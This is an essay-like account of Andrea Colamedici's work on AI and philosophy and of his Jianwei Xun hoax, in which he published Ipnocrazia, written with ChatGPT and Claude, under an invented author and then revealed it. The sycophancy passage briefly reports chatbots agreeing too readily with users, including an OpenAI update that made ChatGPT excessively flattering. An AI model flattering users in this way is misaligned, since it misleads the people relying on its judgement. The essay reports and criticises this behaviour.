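In *Filosofare artificiale*, Colamedici and Gancitano (2025) asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to explain briefly why AI can be a threat to philosophy. Both answers gave four reasons, including that people might hand critical thinking over to machines. Colamedici and Gancitano then had each program criticise the other's answer. ChatGPT's criticism was that Gemini's answer was superficial and short on historical context and examples. When they showed Gemini this criticism, its reply called the points relevant and constructive and listed improvements.

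Colamedici and Gancitano, who think tension moves philosophy forward, concluded that this was only a simulated dialogue because the programs agreed too quickly. In a second experiment they asked each program what the good was "for you". ChatGPT's answer summarised ethical theories and ended with a section headed "My perspective", while Gemini's included a disclaimer that it could not have a personal view and ended with a question about the user's. They preferred Gemini's answer as more transparent and warned that ChatGPT's could mislead people about what it is, though Colamedici himself invented the fictional philosopher Jianwei Xun.

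These were demonstrations more than experiments. A request for a brief explanation tends to produce a list, and the prompts didn't ask the programs to defend their positions. The paper's conclusion that AI could not produce original philosophical ideas therefore rests on a few exchanges with systems that much stronger ones have since replaced. Overall, the paper describes AI as both a threat and an opportunity, and recommends that philosophy courses teach students to evaluate its output critically. It also raises the possibility that philosophers might become "curators" who use AI to explore many ideas and then judge which deserve development.

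The paper contains errors of the kind that a critically literate reader is supposed to catch. Its quotation in favour of AI literacy for philosophers cites page 42 of an article, but the bibliography places that article on pages 3170–3173 of a surgical oncology journal. The paper also refers readers to sections 6.3 and 7, which it does not contain.

### Defending the other side

Another of Colamedici's classroom exercises, which he calls an updated sophistic antilogy, requires no AI. The sophists were travelling teachers in fifth-century Greece, and one of them, Protagoras, reportedly held that there are two opposed arguments on every subject. Colamedici tells students to choose a topic they care about and form pairs. Each student argues against their usual view while their partner defends it. In his example, a student who supports abortion rights has to argue against them.

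For example, a student who thinks publishers should never use AI-generated covers has to defend them. She might argue that a tiny press with no money for an illustrator could not otherwise publish a first novel. Her partner argues for her real position, perhaps by saying that the software depends on the work of artists who weren't paid, so she has to answer a point she believes. She may also notice that he leaves out what she considers her best argument, or that it sounds less convincing when he makes it.

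Colamedici says the purpose is to understand what the other person really thinks, without necessarily changing one's mind. The opponent may have reasonable convictions. If not, the student has at least learned how to help that person see the mistake. He told Di Salvo that students often panic when he gives them a chance to debate, because they are used to treating anyone who disagrees as beyond reach.

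One weakness of this set-up is that the student invents the opposing case herself and may build a weak one, while the partner argues for the student's own side. John Stuart Mill insisted in *On Liberty* that people should hear arguments from those who believe them. To meet this objection, a classmate who holds the opposing view could correct her version in a final round. ChatGPT could also supply a competent opposing case in seconds, but if she just read it out, she would skip the work of finding reasons for a view she dislikes.

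### Courses and the GenIA hub

Colamedici teaches Prompt Thinking at IED, with Gancitano, and at 24Ore Business School. He also teaches a course on Borges and artificial intelligence at the Universidad del Sur in Buenos Aires. Tlon lists these posts as current and a social media course at IULM as a past one. An undated speaker note from the technology company Var Group also lists a course on AI tools in the University of Bologna's master's in journalism. The Piacenza festival's programmes confirm his directorship of the festival, but the evidence for his current teaching posts comes from Tlon and from speaker notes that largely repeat Tlon's biography of him.

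His main research post is at the Academy of Arts and New Technologies (AANT) in Rome, where he is president of GenIA, an AI research hub that Tlon also calls genIALAB. He coordinates its applied research and training for art, design and communication. The fifteen members of its scientific committee include Gancitano, Arcagni and the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove. Tlon describes the hub as a permanent observatory but lists no completed studies.

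Tlon is also a partner in Generativa, an academy on generative AI for people who work in culture. Materahub coordinates the academy, and Sineglossa provides its scientific direction. The first module teaches prompt thinking alongside the cultural history of AI and explainable AI, the study of how to make a system's decisions understandable. Later modules cover data, the use of AI in museums and archives, and law, including the rights that Colamedici says AI companies ignore.

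## Writing with AI under the name Jianwei Xun

In 2024, while he was teaching students to question chatbots, Colamedici used ChatGPT and Claude in a similar way to make a book, *Ipnocrazia*. He published it as the work of Jianwei Xun, supposedly a young philosopher from Hong Kong living in Berlin. A January 2025 notice on Heos.it lists the book at 128 pages and 13 euros, and names Colamedici only as the translator.

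### The argument of the book

The book's thesis is that the powerful no longer need to forbid or censor in the digital age. They keep the public in a "functional trance" by multiplying stories until people have no fixed point from which to judge them. Repetition, alternating shock and reassurance, and more information than anyone can absorb wear down attention and make people suggestible. The book's main examples of these "architects of reality" are Donald Trump and Elon Musk. Fact-checking does little to help, because opponents live in different systems of reality. People need "perceptual sovereignty", the ability to move among these systems while keeping some independence of judgement.

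Much of the book's argument was familiar. In an admiring review, *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*, Cimatti (2025) compared it to Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* and to Plato's cave, which Colamedici and Gancitano had already used for the performance society. In *Recensioni*, a review for the Italian journal *Ipnosi*, the psychologists Mammini and Giaccone (2026) praised the book's vocabulary but found its theory so all-embracing that it seemed dogmatic. They also doubted that most people have the self-awareness that its proposed forms of resistance require. The book is also too pessimistic about fact-checking. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood reported experiments in four countries in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

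### How Colamedici worked with the two programs

In an early 2026 interview with El Cronista, *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA*, Colamedici says he was looking for a word for a new kind of political domination. He says he didn't want to call it "fascism" because people use that word so often that it lets them stop thinking. In April 2025, he told the Argentine newspaper La Nación that he also wanted to demonstrate in practice how people build and spread narratives, as well as describe it.

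Colamedici told La Nación that he began by writing, developing some ideas from his earlier books. He then gave the results to Claude and ChatGPT and asked them to dispute his claims in long conversations. He also picked apart the two programs' positions and set them against each other. Finally, he had to give the text a single style, which he counts among the main difficulties. The word "hypnocracy" came out of these exchanges, and he told El Cronista that he couldn't say whether it was his or the machine's.

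Colamedici asked chatbots for criticism because they tend to agree with their users, which he calls the opposite of thinking. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. But a chatbot asked to find faults will usually produce some, whether or not they matter, so a person still has to decide which criticisms are right.

Neither interview includes drafts or chat logs, and without them outsiders cannot tell how much of the wording came from the programs. Other accounts, including the blog post Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* and a philosophy article by Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, divide the work differently:

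| Account | Colamedici's part | AI's part | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colamedici in La Nación, April 2025 | Wrote the first reflections and ran the debate | Disputed his claims and contributed to shared ideas | None mentioned |
| Colamedici in El Cronista, early 2026 | Wrote text and asked how to improve it | Criticised it | None mentioned |
| Language Log | Had the idea | Wrote the book | None mentioned |
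| Capra | Planned the experiment and led a group | Interacted with the group | A collective |
| Mammini and Giaccone | Directed a group | Served the group as a tool | A collective |

In 2025 Colamedici called Xun a collective name for human and artificial intelligences. By 2026 his emphasis had shifted to his own role as author, with the two AI programs as demanding editors. He said that anyone who tries to write a book with AI gets nonsense, but that the programs are extraordinary when someone shows them a draft and asks what doesn't work. He added that he could have written a similar book alone, though not this one.

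The collective's members are harder to identify. In *Xun, Simone Pollo e l'Accademia come pratica reazionaria*, published in Nazione Indiana in 2025, the writer Giorgiomaria Cornelio recalls a question put to "us" when the Xun collective presented itself at IED in Rome. He doesn't list its members or say what they contributed to the text.

Capra's harshest criticism is that Colamedici wanted to promote critical awareness but used none in writing the book. This conflicts with Colamedici's account of his method, but that account is the only evidence for it.

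### From the book fair to the disclosure

Some sources date the book to 2024 and others to 2025 because it came out in two stages. Nazione Indiana's *IPNOCRAZIA. Trump, Musk e la nuova architettura della realtà* (2024) announced a preview on 8 December 2024 at Più libri più liberi, a book fair in Rome, and a release on 15 January 2025. Colamedici told La Nación that the first printing was seventy numbered copies; these may have been the copies for the fair. Tlon's *Hypnocracy* (2025), the publisher's page about the book, dates it to January 2024, which must be a mistake.

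The announcement included a translator's note in which Colamedici wrote that he had immediately felt he was looking at something rare. He added that some people already considered Xun the heir of Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulation, and others the heir of Byung-Chul Han. It is unclear who these people could have been, since this was supposedly Xun's first book.

The idea spread quickly. On 14 February Gianluca Misuraca, a specialist in technology diplomacy, introduced it at a round table in Cannes, and on 26 March El País covered the debate. Le Figaro interviewed Xun, and the French journal Le Grand Continent published an essay under his name.

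Cimatti's review appeared on 28 February. He called the book honest and direct, and was relieved to find an author who didn't complain about AI. He also came close to discovering the deception. One chapter describes an experiment in Berlin in which a researcher called Marcus Heidemann spread a fake philosophy book by an invented Japanese author through German society. Cimatti searched online and found no trace of the experiment or Heidemann. He concluded that Xun was playing with the reader, but didn't question whether Xun existed.

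On 4 April 2025 Sabina Minardi revealed in the Italian magazine L'Espresso that Colamedici had invented Xun. The same day Le Grand Continent published an interview in which "Xun" described himself as a *dispositif*, a device created through dialogue between Colamedici and generative AI. The journal recalled this in its invitation to a later debate, *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025). Xun's website, which had presented him as a philosopher and cultural analyst, now described him as a collaboration between human and artificial intelligence. On 7 April El País reported the affair and said it had removed its article of 26 March.

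The disclosure brought the book much of its international fame. Tlon's page suggests that The New York Times, Le Monde and Wired took up the book's theses as soon as it came out, but the headlines it lists from them are all about the hidden AI or the missing author.

Accounts conflict on how the disclosure happened. El Austral de Osorno's *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025), an EFE news agency report, says Minardi had doubts about the writing and tried to contact the author. According to La Nación, she found Colamedici instead, and he confessed because he was cornered. Colamedici later told El Cronista that he had scheduled the disclosure and that Minardi had been "part of the game" since late December.

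The simultaneous publication in two countries suggests that Colamedici helped arrange the final step. According to Tlon, Minardi also sits on the scientific committee of Colamedici's research hub, genIALAB, so the two are evidently on good terms. Neither fact shows what they agreed in December. If Colamedici's version is right, the story of a journalist unmasking a fake philosopher was also partly a performance.

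### Pseudonym, heteronym, ghostwriting or hoax

A pseudonym is another name for a real author. Elena Ferrante is one, and readers know that the writer has chosen to stay hidden. The Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa used the word "heteronym" for invented authors with lives, styles and opinions of their own. In ghostwriting, one person writes a text and another signs it. A hoax makes people believe something false, often so that its maker can reveal the truth later, as the physicist Alan Sokal did after publishing a nonsensical article in a cultural studies journal in 1996.

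Gregory Kusnick, a commenter on Language Log, argued that Colamedici is the author and Xun his pseudonym, since the theory is his and he says he believes it. That is a sensible answer to who is responsible for the text, but Colamedici also posed as the book's translator and recommended it to readers as someone else's discovery, which using a pseudonym doesn't require. Ghostwriting is the least fitting description, because Xun did not exist and so could not have put his name to someone else's work.

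MOW's *Truffa o genialata* defends the book and proposes thinking of Xun as a collective like Luther Blissett, a name that Italian activists shared in the 1990s. The book cites Luther Blissett with approval. However, anyone could sign with that name, whereas Colamedici's own company published Xun.

Xun is best described as a heteronym that Colamedici used for a hoax. He had a birthplace, a home and an outsider's point of view, though his opinions were largely Colamedici's. The hoax ended on 4 April 2025, and since then Colamedici has used the heteronym openly.

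### The case for hiding the author

Colamedici defends the concealment by pointing to the book's subject, the use of stories to manipulate people's sense of reality. He told El Cronista that giving people the right explanation changes nothing if they are asleep, so they had to experience the manipulation themselves. They could do that only while they believed Xun was real, so in his view the concealment was part of the work and the disclosure completed it. He accepts that he used the methods he was criticising, and calls this a paradox that suits an absurd situation.

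The book describes platforms and politicians who flood people with incompatible stories. Colamedici manipulated readers in a somewhat different way, using a foreign name, a flattering note and the reputation of a real publisher. This showed that editors and reviewers rely on credentials they seldom check. Sokal had shown something similar without social media or AI, so the trick's success is weak evidence for a new regime of power.

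It is also unclear whether readers learned what he intended. Cooley (2025), in *Authored Intelligence*, concluded from the affair that the idea of an AI author alarms people more than media manipulation does. No one tested whether people who had believed Xun was real became better at spotting invented experts.

In a public post that Cornelio quotes, the moral philosopher Simone Pollo called the operation "morally deplorable" and said that the remedy for deception is to defend places where people practise trust and truthfulness. He argued that such an imposture has value if it unmasks someone's power. Cornelio replied that this was moralistic, and that criticism can work by using the strategies of power. His reply explains why an artist might deceive an audience, but the readers of *Ipnocrazia* had bought what looked like an ordinary essay and, unlike people who go to a magic show, had not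 agreed to be fooled.

Under Cornelio's article, Ornella Tajani wrote that Colamedici seemed to have used the power of AI mainly to sell. Colamedici told La Nación that he had no particular commercial aim, and the first printing of seventy copies supports him. But he co-founded the publishing house that profited from three reprints in a month, and the disclosure itself had market value. According to the summary of *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts* (Lacroix, 2025), an interview in *Philosophie magazine*, the book's origin and reception so astonished the magazine that it bought the French rights. None of this proves that Colamedici did it for money, but he decided how long to deceive readers and had a financial interest in that decision.

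Colamedici could have invented an Italian author to hide the use of AI, but he chose one from Hong Kong. He told El Cronista that he picked the city because it lies on the border between East and West, and told La Nación that he had tried to avoid stereotypes. Readers still applied them to Xun. Cimatti suggested that thinkers from the East can innocently rediscover what the West has long known, and attributed the book's ending to Xun's distance from Western ideas of the self. La Nación even called Xun Korean. This is good evidence that a name can shape how people read a text, but Colamedici obtained it by borrowing a background that real Hong Kong writers have to live with.

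Colamedici has since said that he invented no history for Xun, who was "only a name" onto which people projected things. His own translator's note contradicts this by describing Xun as a very young Chinese philosopher with a growing reputation. The Italian news site Terzogiornale adds that Xun had publications and a Wikipedia page, though anyone could have written the page.

The defence also depends on Colamedici having planned from the beginning to tell the truth, which a dated research plan could settle. Tlon dates the project to 2024–2025, the same years as his fellowship at the University of Foggia, and Capra writes that he planned it as an experiment. Neither cites a document from before publication. The university's lists of research grants, such as Università di Foggia's *Atti concessione borse ricerca 2023* (2024), give each holder's name, project title and call for applications.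 Colamedici is not on the 2023 list, but his post began in 2024 and these lists cover only one type of grant. A project title or ethics approval from before December 2024 would support his account. Without one, the fellowship shows only that he had a university post at the time.

### The charge that the book broke EU law

When El País withdrew its article, it said that Colamedici had never disclosed the use of AI and that this violated EU law. The relevant rule, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, requires those who use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. An essay on Trump, Musk and political manipulation could well fall under it.

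But Article 50 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026, more than eighteen months after the book reached the shops. In April 2025 only a few parts of the Act applied, mainly its general provisions, a duty to promote AI literacy and a list of banned practices. The list includes deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Buying a 13-euro essay by an invented author is very unlikely to count as significant harm.

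Even today the rule would probably not apply to the book. It exempts text that has had human review or editorial control, if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Colamedici says he reviewed and reworked everything, and Edizioni Tlon published the result as its own book. The exemption doesn't require the named author to exist. El País was entitled to remove an article that presented Xun as real, but the legal charge was wrong. A buyer who felt cheated would have a better case under consumer law, which prohibits misleading descriptions of products, though a false author biography might not be enough.

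### Xun after the disclosure

Colamedici kept writing as Xun. In autumn 2025, *Purple Magazine* published the essay *hypnocracy* (Xun, 2025), with a note explaining that Colamedici had created the author with language models. In January 2026, the Canadian magazine *The Walrus* published *Trump Is the Greatest Hypnotist of Our Time* (Xun, 2026). This piece opens with the Berlin experiment, which it attributes to researchers at the Freie Universität and calls one of the most significant of its kind. It was public by then that Xun was invented, but a reader who started with this piece would still find an apparently fictitious study presented as fact.

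A second Xun book was due in Italy at the end of February 2026. It critiques "generative reason", and its Spanish title is *Pensar en prompts* ("Thinking in prompts"). Colamedici had told La Nación that he also wanted to develop "co-cognition protocols", stricter procedures that researchers and artists could use to think with AI.

In April 2025, Colamedici told The New York Times that he had wanted the book to show the danger of "cognitive apathy", which could develop if people leave their thinking to AI and neglect their own discernment. Delight Springs' blog post *A.I. Can Trick You* (2025), which excerpts the article, also includes his description of two extremes he meets in schools: many students want to rely on AI for everything, and many teachers think it is inherently wrong.

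He also told La Nación that people who use AI uncritically come to think alike, which he called "cognitive homologation", and that societies should not hand vital sectors to private AI companies. He made his best-known book with the products of two such companies. He explains this with a remark he attributes to the artist Nam June Paik, about getting to know technology in order to hate it better.

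Colamedici took the story of Xun to Congreso Futuro 2026, a science and ideas festival in Chile. He spoke there before the El Cronista interview, and the Chilean news site El Mostrador was still covering his appearance on 3 December 2026. The headline of El Mostrador's *Hipnocracia* (2026) presents the fictitious author as a warning about the dangers of AI. At the festival, Colamedici called himself an "enthusiastic apocalyptic". Explaining this to El Cronista, he said that people are obviously destroying everything, that he loves being on the edge of the abyss, and that it will be beautiful if they save themselves.
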